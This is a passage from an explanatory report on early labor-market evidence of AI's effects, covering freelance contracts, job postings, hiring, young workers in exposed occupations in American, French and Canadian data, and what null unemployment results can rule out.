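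Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with official employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. This is weak support because it compares one forecast with another, and they acknowledge that past official projections did little better than extending existing trends. A stronger test would compare exposure scores with what later happened to the jobs. It is too early to do that for AI over a decade, but economists have done it for offshoring.

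### The offshoring precedent

In 2007, many Americans worried that the internet would let companies move office work to countries such as India. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) ranked 817 occupations by how easily someone abroad could do the work, and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could be moved abroad, either already or within a decade or two. Data entry scored 100, the maximum, and medical transcription scored 95.

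Blinder wanted to calculate the ranking mechanically from O\*NET but found its descriptions too vague. For example, they rate communication with people outside the organization as important for editors but don't show that most of it happens by email. An earlier index based on where in the country people worked had rated lawyers and judges as highly tradable and data entry keyers as almost impossible to move. Blinder therefore relied on judgment, as Eloundou and colleagues later did.

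In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared the ranking with a decade of employment data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshoring risk and job growth. Most of the jobs that Blinder had considered vulnerable kept growing, but a growing share of the people in high-scoring jobs worked from home. The technology that made it possible to do a job from abroad also made it possible to do it at home. Ozimek worked for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that benefits from remote work, but the employment figures came from the Census Bureau.

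Blinder wrote that only a fraction of these jobs would move abroad. The ranking identified fairly well which jobs the technology could change, but did not show whether employers would use it to replace American workers. AI exposure scores have the same limitation. Offshoring is a less reassuring precedent for how many jobs AI will eventually replace, because an employer who moves work abroad still has to find, pay and manage people there, while one who automates it may not need anyone.

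## Which labor statistics would move first

An employer who needs less human work because of AI can stop ordering from freelancers or leave vacancies unfilled at almost no cost. Dismissing an employee can mean severance pay and a legal dispute, and the firm loses someone it may need again if the software doesn't work well enough. Employers are therefore likely to cut freelance work and hiring first, so statistics on those should move before statistics on layoffs.

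| Statistic, in expected order | Reason for its place | Another reason it might move |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance contracts | A client can simply not order the next job | Clients give the work to their own staff |
| Job postings | An employer can withdraw an advertisement in a day | Employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill |
| Hires | Recruitment takes weeks or months, so hires follow postings | Fewer employees quit, so fewer need replacing |
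| Hours | Cutting overtime is cheaper than cutting jobs | Workers choose shorter hours |
| Headcount | It falls only when leavers outnumber hires | Demand for the firm's products changes |
| Unemployment | It rises only if people without work keep looking for it | More people enter the labor force |
| Wages | Most employers revise pay about once a year and rarely cut it | Firms hire fewer beginners, which raises average pay |

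This order should hold best where dismissal is expensive, as it is for permanent employees in France. In the United States, most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so headcount might follow hires more closely. The order also assumes that firms are unsure how much work AI can take over. If firms were certain, they could close whole departments at once, and hires, headcount and unemployment would move almost together.

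### What a cut in hiring does to headcount

Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers, of whom 3 percent leave each month, and normally replaces all 30. Because of AI it then hires only 24 people a month, a cut of 20 percent, but dismisses nobody. If the same share of the remaining workers keeps leaving, headcount after t months is:

headcount = 1,000 × (1 − c × (1 − (1 − s)^t))

Here c is the cut in hiring (0.2) and s is the share of workers who leave each month (0.03). The table also includes a workplace where 1.5 percent leave each month.

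| | 3% leave each month | 1.5% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Hires, first month | −20% | −20% |
| Headcount after one month | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| Headcount after one year | −6.1% | −3.3% |
| Headcount after two years | −10.4% | −6.1% |
| Headcount in the long run | −20% | −20% |

When an employer cuts hiring, the number of hires falls by the full amount at once, but the full effect on headcount takes years to appear, and longer where turnover is lower. This matters for AI because many of the jobs exposed to it are in offices, where turnover is usually lower than in restaurants or shops. Without dismissals, headcount would fall by at most 31 percent in a year at the higher turnover rate and 17 percent at the lower, even if the employer stopped hiring altogether.

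Headcount reacts sooner in a narrow age group, because people also leave the group by getting older. If another 2 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each month, and hiring is the only way into the group, the same 20 percent cut in hiring shrinks the group by about 9 percent in the first year. This may be partly why American payroll records show a gap among early-career workers and none among experienced ones.

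The signal is also weak at first. If hires are independent of one another, an employer who averages 30 a month will make between 19 and 41 in most months, so a month with 24 is not unusual. Adding up hires across thousands of employers removes that kind of variation, but not the variation caused by interest rates or a weak economy, which affect many employers at once.

The American labor market fit the pattern in early 2026, when employers cut back on hiring without dismissing many people. Moretti, in *What the jobs report won't show*, a newsletter from the expense-software company Ramp, reports that the hires rate fell to 3.1 percent in February, the lowest since April 2020. Yet unemployment was only 4.3 percent in March, and new claims for unemployment benefits soon dropped to their lowest level since 1969. But anything that makes employers cautious would have the same result, so the pattern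 alone doesn't point to AI.

### Freelance contracts

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork around the releases of ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. They found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both work and income. According to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*, these freelancers became 1.2 percent less likely to get any work in a given month and took 4.7 percent fewer jobs.

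Those numbers are small and concern AI models far weaker than today's, but the speed of the change is more remarkable. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by August 2023 the business school of Washington University in St. Louis had described the results (WashU Olin, *Study*, 2023). "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui explained there. In an article for Brookings, the three economists add that ordinary employment contracts adjust more slowly, so conventional employment statistics may miss the early use of AI.

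Later studies found larger effects. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that, compared with more manual work, postings fell by 21 percent for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate and by 17 percent for image creation. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest declines in short-term jobs, which clients can most easily stop ordering. In work that AI complements, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

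Moretti reports, using Ramp's records of its customers' spending, that 58.5 percent of the businesses that paid freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely by the first quarter of 2026, up 8 percentage points from three quarters earlier. Some would have stopped anyway, since a firm that needed a website in 2022 may not need another. Online labor marketplaces' share of total spending also fell, from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.10 percent, while AI model providers' share rose from zero to almost 6 percent. This rise is more than ten times as large as the fall, so most of the AI spending cannot have come out of freelancers' pay.

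Freelance work may be a poor guide to what will happen to employees. A client who orders a product description is buying a single task, and AI can do all of it. If the O-ring argument is right, an employee whose job includes that task may become more valuable once AI does it. Clients may also have given their own staff AI tools and taken the work back in-house, in which case fewer freelance contracts would mean more secure jobs for employees.

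Experienced employees have fared better than young ones, but skill alone may not explain the difference. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than others after generative AI arrived. Experienced employees may be protected partly because they are expensive to dismiss, and probably also because they know their own firm's customers and systems, which freelancers usually don't.

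### Job postings

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Audoly, Guerin and Topa of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested whether AI had reduced demand for workers. They used American postings from company websites and job boards to compare occupations that had an observed exposure to AI of at least 20 percent with all other occupations. If AI had cut demand, postings for the two groups should have moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release and diverged afterward.

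Job postings for exposed occupations fell behind those for other occupations, but the decline began before 2022 and did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped widening after 2023, even though AI was improving and spreading. Within the exposed occupations, junior postings did not fall relative to senior ones. The three economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but was not its main cause.

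The gap's early start is strong evidence that AI did not cause all of it, since employers could not have been responding to a product that didn't exist yet. AI could still have had a smaller effect later by keeping the gap open if the original cause faded after 2022, but the postings don't show that it did.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about junior jobs. Revelio, which sells workforce data, finds that since October 2022 postings have fallen in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with the drop concentrated at junior levels. Both results can be correct because they use different comparisons. Suppose junior and senior postings both fall by 20 percent in exposed occupations, while in unexposed ones junior postings hold steady and senior postings fall by 15 percent. The New York economists, who compare junior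 with senior jobs within exposed occupations, would find no difference. Revelio, which compares exposed with unexposed jobs at each level, would find junior postings 20 points behind and senior postings 5 points behind.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reports that employers in its data adjusted senior job postings earlier than junior ones. Postings therefore don't yet support a firm conclusion about whether AI affects junior workers first.

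Revelio interprets the decline as employers hiring less in exposed occupations because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they have deployed it. If that is right, postings can fall before AI does any of the work, which would make them an unusually early indicator, but they would fall even if those expectations turned out to be wrong.

### Why the earliest series are also the noisiest

Employers can easily add or remove job postings, so postings can respond quickly to AI, but they also change for many reasons unrelated to it. Employers often make these decisions for minor reasons and later reverse them. An employer can advertise a job to see who applies, leave an old advertisement up for months, or post one opening in five cities.

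The link between postings and hires has weakened as well. Revelio Labs finds that postings per outside hire have risen for six years. The rise began before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause, but it may have contributed. Applicants can now use AI to produce polished applications with little effort, which makes it harder for employers to recognize strong candidates. AI has also made job advertisements easier to write.

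A rise in the number of postings per hire can hide the kind of drop in hiring that researchers are looking for. Suppose employers publish 2,000 postings in each of two years but make 1,000 hires in the first and 800 in the second. Postings per hire rise from 2 to 2.5, so the number of postings stays the same even though hiring has fallen by a fifth.

The content of postings changes too. Wang, Wei and Wang had an LLM read 9.4 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and rate how exposed the tasks in each were to AI. From the third quarter of 2023, average exposure was lower than before. A shift in hiring toward less exposed jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline. Another 39.5 percent came from changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job, which a count of postings by occupation would miss. Some of those changes may be only in wording, because an employer who has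 a chatbot write the posting may get a different list of tasks for an unchanged job.

Public discussion of LLMs may shift even before job postings do. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua et al., 2025) tracked how much Reddit users and news articles discussed LLMs in connection with 13 groups of occupations. It found that surges in discussion came one to seven months before changes in postings, net hiring and the length of unemployment. But the statistical analysis covers only June 2022 to June 2024 and includes many combinations of occupation, outcome and delay, so some of these relationships could easily be coincidences.

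### Hires, hours and headcount

France is a good place to test whether hires move before headcount, because researchers there can use official declarations of every permanent hire and every termination of a permanent contract. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, uses these records from January 2019 to March 2026. The researchers used an LLM to help sort more than 1,500 occupations by exposure to AI. Translators and journalists were among the most exposed, and Actu Alt Plus' *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) lists nurses and childminders among the least.

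Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The difference is smaller among older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year.

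Terminations also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed, which helps explain why headcount may barely move. In the example with 1,000 workers and 3 percent turnover, a 28.3 percent cut in hiring would by itself reduce headcount by 8.7 percent in a year. If departures also drop by 23 percent, about 21.5 people join each month and 23.1 leave, so headcount falls by only 2 percent. The two declines are probably connected. People are less likely to quit when few other employers are hiring, and there are fewer new recruits, who are the most likely to leave.

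Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This fits the expected order, but it isn't quite comparable to the hiring figures, which cover young people and compare occupations. The headcount figures cover all employees and compare firms, so a firm that stopped hiring young accountants and took on more salespeople would show no decline. Firms that adopt AI may also have already been growing faster, as Revelio Labs found in the United States, and that growth could hide job losses.

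In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), writing for INSEE, the French statistics office, point to signs that employment in computer programming began to decline about two years before they wrote, in both France and the United States, while the value of the field's output kept rising. The decline seems to have mainly affected young people entering the field. Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so it makes sense that their employment would change earlier than that of other occupations.

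The evidence for the later places in the order is weaker. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the American household survey to compare the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25. Hours were shorter, employment lower and unemployment higher in occupations whose exposure to AI had risen more. Dominski and Lee expected firms to change hours before jobs, but comparing two winters cannot show which changed first. In their year-by-year analysis, unemployment rose in the first year and employment fell in the second, the reverse of the expected order.

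They caution that this may result from the survey's rule of assigning unemployed people to their last occupation. That rule also misses the people a hiring freeze affects first, because a graduate who has never had a job has no last occupation and so doesn't appear in any occupation's unemployment rate.

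## Employment of young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment concerns US workers aged 22 to 25. Payroll records show that their employment has fallen in occupations highly exposed to AI and grown in others. Government data show a similar pattern, but its size depends on the source, and unemployment has not risen correspondingly.

### The Stanford and ADP study

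Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. This balanced panel covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Compared with the American economy, it has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops and restaurants. About 30 percent of the records had no job title, so the economists used the same worker's title from another month where they could.

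They sorted occupations into five groups (quintiles) using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers and customer service representatives have high exposure, for example, and nursing aides have low exposure. The study reports six facts about the period from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026:

1. There is no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile.
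2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Their employment is 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.
4. The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in the top exposure quintile than in the bottom one.
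5. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more as an assistant, employment was flat or rose.
6. Base pay has changed little. The pay data leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares.

The Banque de France study found the same combination of fewer hires and fewer departures.

The study's most direct evidence that AI is involved is the link between automation and slower employment growth among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records of conversations with Claude to separate automated use from assisting use. Where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and hardly different for those over 50. Assisting use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was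 associated with slightly faster growth among workers aged 41 to 49. A recession or a rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

The decline also varied by state. In the states that use Claude most for their size, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent, and the drop was smallest in the states that use it least. However, states that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

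### How the 19 percent gap arises

The 19 percent figure is a kept-pace gap, which measures how far a group's employment falls short of where it would be had it grown like a comparison group's:

kept-pace gap = 1 − (growth factor of the group ÷ growth factor of the comparison group)

Young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The growth factors, employment at the end of the period divided by employment at the start, were therefore 0.89 and 1.10. The first is about 19 percent lower than the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

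Nearly half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. If employment there had stayed flat, the gap would be 11 percent. A gap of 19 percent could also arise while employment grows in both groups, for instance if it rises by 5 percent in exposed occupations and by 30 percent in others.

Treating the whole gap as an effect of AI assumes that exposed employment would otherwise have grown by 10 percent too. That may be wrong even if AI did reduce hiring. If a graduate can't find a job as a programmer and becomes a nursing aide, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, so one person's change of occupation affects the gap twice.

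In November 2022, the two most exposed quintiles of occupations had about 57 percent of the jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25. Falling employment in those quintiles reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percent, and growth in the other three added about 4 percent. Overall, the group's employment fell by only 1.9 percent, while employment of workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent.

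The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, reported a headline relative decline of 13 percent, and a later version with data to September 2025 reported 16 percent. Both figures adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so if a company cut hiring by a tenth across all jobs, the cut would not count as an effect of exposure. The August 2026 version instead reports the kept-pace gap, which is 19 percent and does not include this adjustment. Because the method changed, the rise from 13 to 19 percent exaggerates how quickly the gap grew.

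Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen prefer the new measure because it requires no modeling choices. They also acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates varied more with the details of the method after they improved their data processing. The kept-pace gap is easier to check, but it is weaker evidence about causes because firms with many young workers in exposed jobs may have struggled for reasons other than AI.

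The decline has sped up. According to Fortune (2026), employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percent in the period to April 2024 and by more than 4 percent a year after that.

### Earlier trends, education and national surveys

The study presents its results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effects. *Looking for the Ladder*, by two economists for the Economic Innovation Group, attributes the decline to rising interest rates instead.

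Young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, it held up much better in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed. By mid-2020, the most exposed quintile had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–2019. It lost that gain by November 2022 and fell another 17 points by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

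That is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline is a return to normal. But the most exposed quintile lost ground at about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. AI could explain the later decline only if its effect took over just as the pandemic's effect ran out, and at roughly the same pace. A slower change that began before 2022, such as the spread of remote work, could explain the decline without that coincidence.

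The results are also weaker when the study compares occupations with similar shares of college graduates. This adjustment reduces the shortfall in young workers' employment growth in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed, from 18 points to 9, with a margin of error that just includes zero. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs.

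Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects work. Language models are good at reproducing the textbook knowledge that schools teach, so adjusting for education could remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure. They also found a clear gap in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. They treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a plausible range. Payroll records alone can't narrow that range much, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

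The gap is much larger in the ADP sample than in the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. In the ADP data, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 13 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, it was 2 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

| Sector | Difference in ADP data | Difference in the survey |
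|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources match closely for the first sector. Part of the discrepancy in the second may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents to represent the population. Without the weights, the survey's overall difference grows from 2 points to 5, which still leaves more than half of the discrepancy unexplained. Some young people may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll records would show job losses that did not occur in the economy as a whole.

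### Other government data

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, looked for the same pattern in the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which combine administrative records on employers and their workers. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. By this measure, an accountant at a construction company counts as less exposed than a janitor at a software company. Even so, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments, while employment in less exposed industries was stable.

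Reduced hiring was again the main reason. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because fewer young people worked in these industries. For example, if an employer with 1,000 young workers cuts its hires from 100 a quarter to 88, its hiring rate falls from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. If its young workforce later shrinks to 880, the rate returns to 10 percent, even though the employer still hires 12 percent fewer people than before.

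Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out. This timing seems to point to AI, but it also raises doubt because few firms could have adopted the technology and reorganized around it within months. Employers may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have happened at about the same time. Some of Tucker's estimates also show shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic.

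Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extended the test to the end of 2025 with the same Census records, and to September 2026 with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey. They also subtracted any difference among older workers, to isolate what is specific to the young. Written with growth factors, their measure is:

adjusted gap = 1 − (young exposed ÷ young other) ÷ (older exposed ÷ older other)

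Their results are converted to percentages here. "Exposed" means the top fifth of industries in the Census records and the top fifth of occupations in the survey.

| Change in employment since 2022 | Census records, 21 states | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed | −13% | 0% |
| Young workers, other | +9% | +8% |
| Older workers, exposed | +2% | +9% |
| Older workers, other | +7% | +4% |
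| Kept-pace gap for young workers | 20% | 7% |
| Adjusted gap | 16% | 12% |

The Census records come close to the Stanford result, with young workers' employment in exposed occupations 20 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment elsewhere. In the household survey, their employment in exposed occupations did not fall, and it lagged only because employment grew elsewhere. The adjusted gap is larger than 7 percent because older workers did better in exposed occupations than in others.

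The survey result is also fragile. Its margin of error is about 2 to 21 percent. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, instead of adding up all the workers, the gap shrank to 2 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The survey shows almost no gap before July 2025, but it could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percent or more in that period.

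Meng and Chen then applied the same sorting of industries to two earlier recessions and their aftermaths, and found adjusted gaps of 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession. Language models could not have caused these gaps, so young workers in these industries apparently fall behind whenever employers cut back. After those recessions, however, older workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 7 percent, whereas recently it seems to have grown slightly. The recent gap is also unusually large for a period without a recession. In such periods between 2004 and 2019, the measure mostly ranged from a gap of 8 percent to a lead of 9 percent.

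It is less clear that AI exposure is the cause, rather than something else about these industries. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels at random among all industries, they almost never got a result as large as the one from the actual labels. When they shuffled the labels only within broad sectors, such as manufacturing or finance, about 12 percent of the shuffles gave a result that large.

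Meng and Chen's work also complicates the claim that reduced hiring explains the gap. A firm that hires ten people in January and loses all of them in February records ten hires and ten separations, but its employment at the end of the quarter is unchanged. When they counted such short jobs, separations accounted for about four-fifths of the net change in the Census records. When they excluded these jobs, hiring accounted for about three-fifths. Employment fell by the same amount either way. Tucker's result concerns hires who stay at least until the end of the quarter, which is probably closer to what people mean by getting a job.

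Canadian data give less support to the idea that AI has reduced employment. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Some of the trends they found began before ChatGPT, and they could not tell whether recent changes came from AI or from other causes, such as rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States.

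A newer Statistics Canada study of young people found little sign that AI was responsible for the decline in their hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians' job prospects, points out that many of them work as cashiers or shelf stockers, and that vacancies for such jobs have fallen more sharply than for other jobs. A language model can't stock shelves, so weak hiring of young people is not by itself a sign of AI. The American pattern is more specific, because young people's employment in less exposed occupations has grown.

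### How employment can fall while unemployment stays flat

If employers hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, unemployment among recent graduates might rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this using household survey data for June, July and August 2026. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared those months with other summers. They defined the group by education rather than previous occupation, which let them include graduates who had never had a job.

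Unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher than in the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", who say they want a job but are not actively looking for one. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

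Using 2024 and 2025 as comparison years makes the test less sensitive, because if AI had already reduced hiring by then, unemployment in those summers would include part of its effect. By the Stanford measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by only four points before the summer of 2026. But a slow rise in unemployment since 2022 would not necessarily be due to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations.

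The employment and unemployment results can both be right. Take 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, of whom 720 have jobs and 50 are looking for one. Suppose employment changes as it did in the ADP data:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in exposed occupations | 410 | 365 |
| Employed in other occupations | 310 | 341 |
| Total employed | 720 | 706 |

With growth of 10 percent, exposed occupations would have employed 451 of these people. They employ 86 fewer, which is the 19 percent gap. But only 14 fewer people have jobs overall, because employment in other occupations grew. If all 14 look for work, the unemployment rate rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. If they go to graduate school instead, it rises only to 6.6 percent. If they find part-time jobs, or jobs at firms outside the sample, it doesn't rise at all.

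Data from the household survey are consistent with the milder versions of this example. According to Meng and Chen, 72.3 percent of people aged 22 to 25 had a job in the first ten months of 2022, and 72.0 percent did between July 2025 and September 2026. They also found no change in young workers' relative unemployment in exposed occupations. For workers of all ages, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that unemployment has risen in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than in the least exposed.

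Young people can be worse off even when unemployment is flat. An accounting graduate who works full-time in a warehouse is employed, but may earn less and learn little that would help in a later accounting job.

### What the gap may foretell about older workers

Whether older workers will be affected next depends on why employers hire fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely most on codified knowledge, but this pattern disappears after the same adjustment. If this explanation is right, older workers will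 be affected in the same way only if AI becomes able to replace their tacit knowledge.

Alternatively, AI may be able to do older workers' jobs too, but employers find it cheaper to stop hiring than to dismiss people. The gap among young workers would then be an early sign of what other workers will face. Experienced workers who change jobs can help distinguish the two explanations, since employers have to hire them as well. In the ADP data, firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than their usual turnover would explain, but did not do so for experienced workers. Starting pay also rose slightly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs than for those in other jobs. So far, this evidence favors the explanation based on knowledge.

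The evidence on whether older workers are affected is mixed. In the Census records, employment of workers aged 35 to 44 grew by 2 percent in exposed industries and 7 percent in others, a gap of about 5 percent that is probably not due to chance. The household survey shows a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction.

The gap will also move up the age range as today's young workers get older. In the household survey, Meng and Chen estimate it at 12 percent for ages 22 to 25, 8 percent for ages 26 to 29, and practically zero for ages 30 to 34. Most people aged 26 to 29 in mid-2026 were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out, so some of their gap may come from jobs they failed to get at the start of their careers. By 2031, there could be a gap among 32-year-olds even if no employer had replaced an experienced worker with AI. A gap among 45-year-olds in 2031 would be much stronger evidence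 that AI was replacing experienced workers, because people that age would have started their careers long before ChatGPT.

Reduced hiring today could make experienced workers more valuable later. If accounting firms take on half as many trainees, they will have fewer accountants to promote to senior roles in ten years. If AI still can't do senior accountants' work by then, firms will compete for the remaining ones, and their pay should rise. If AI can do that work, firms will not need to replace senior accountants who leave. Payroll records from 2026 would look the same in both cases.

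## Economy-wide employment and what a null result rules out

Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so even a large drop in their hiring could leave national employment almost unchanged. Economists have therefore also looked for effects of AI on workers of all ages. Most of these studies have produced a null result, or no effect distinguishable from zero. A null result can rule out only effects large enough for the study to have detected.

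### Null results and detectable effects

An estimate from a survey has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers drew a new sample. By convention, they treat effects within about two standard errors of the estimate as compatible with the data:

range of compatible effects = estimate ± 2 × standard error

A result is null if the range within two standard errors of the estimate includes zero. Suppose two studies both estimate that AI has raised unemployment in exposed jobs by 0.2 percentage points. The first has a standard error of 0.5 points, so its range runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.2. The second has a much smaller sample and a standard error of 3 points, so its range runs from a fall of 5.8 points to a rise of 6.2. A newspaper could report both as "no effect found", but the first study excludes a rise of 2 points, while the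 second can't exclude a rise of 5 points, as large as the one in the United States during the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

The detectable effect is the smallest effect that a dataset and method can distinguish from chance. It has to be at least two standard errors, or 1 point in the first study. If the true effect is exactly 1 point, the study will still miss it about half the time, because about half of all possible samples will give a lower estimate. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4 points, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

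### Unemployment in the most exposed jobs

In the study that introduced observed exposure, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory used the monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 percent with no exposure. After ChatGPT came out, unemployment rose slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

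They estimate that their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the most exposed quarter. If unemployment stays the same for everyone else, that corresponds to a quarter of a point nationally:

rise in national unemployment = 1 point × ¼ = 0.25 points

The American labor force has about 172 million people, so a quarter of a percentage point is about 430,000 people. AI could therefore have put several hundred thousand people out of work without Massenkoff and McCrory being able to tell.

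Massenkoff and McCrory would have detected mass layoffs among the workers most exposed to AI. If employers dismissed the most exposed tenth of all workers, the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter would rise from 3 to 43 percent, because two-fifths of that quarter would have lost their jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the national rate would rise from 4 to 13 percent (simple addition gives nearly 14). They also consider a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which the most exposed quarter's rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent, and conclude that this should be visible too.

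Two other estimates from 2026 find that AI has increased unemployment slightly. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that, on net, AI raised national unemployment by 0.1 percentage points and reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump, by about 0.2 percentage points. The table compares these estimates with Anthropic's threshold, assuming all the extra unemployment fell on the most exposed quarter.

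| Scenario | Rise in the most exposed quarter | Rise in national unemployment | Could Anthropic's test detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers dismiss the most exposed tenth | 40 points | 9 to 10 points | Yes |
| White-collar recession | 3 points | 0.75 points | Yes |
| Anthropic's threshold | 1 point | 0.25 points | About half the time |
| Ahn and Carollo's estimate | 0.8 points | 0.2 points | Probably not |
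| Goldman Sachs' estimate | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | No |

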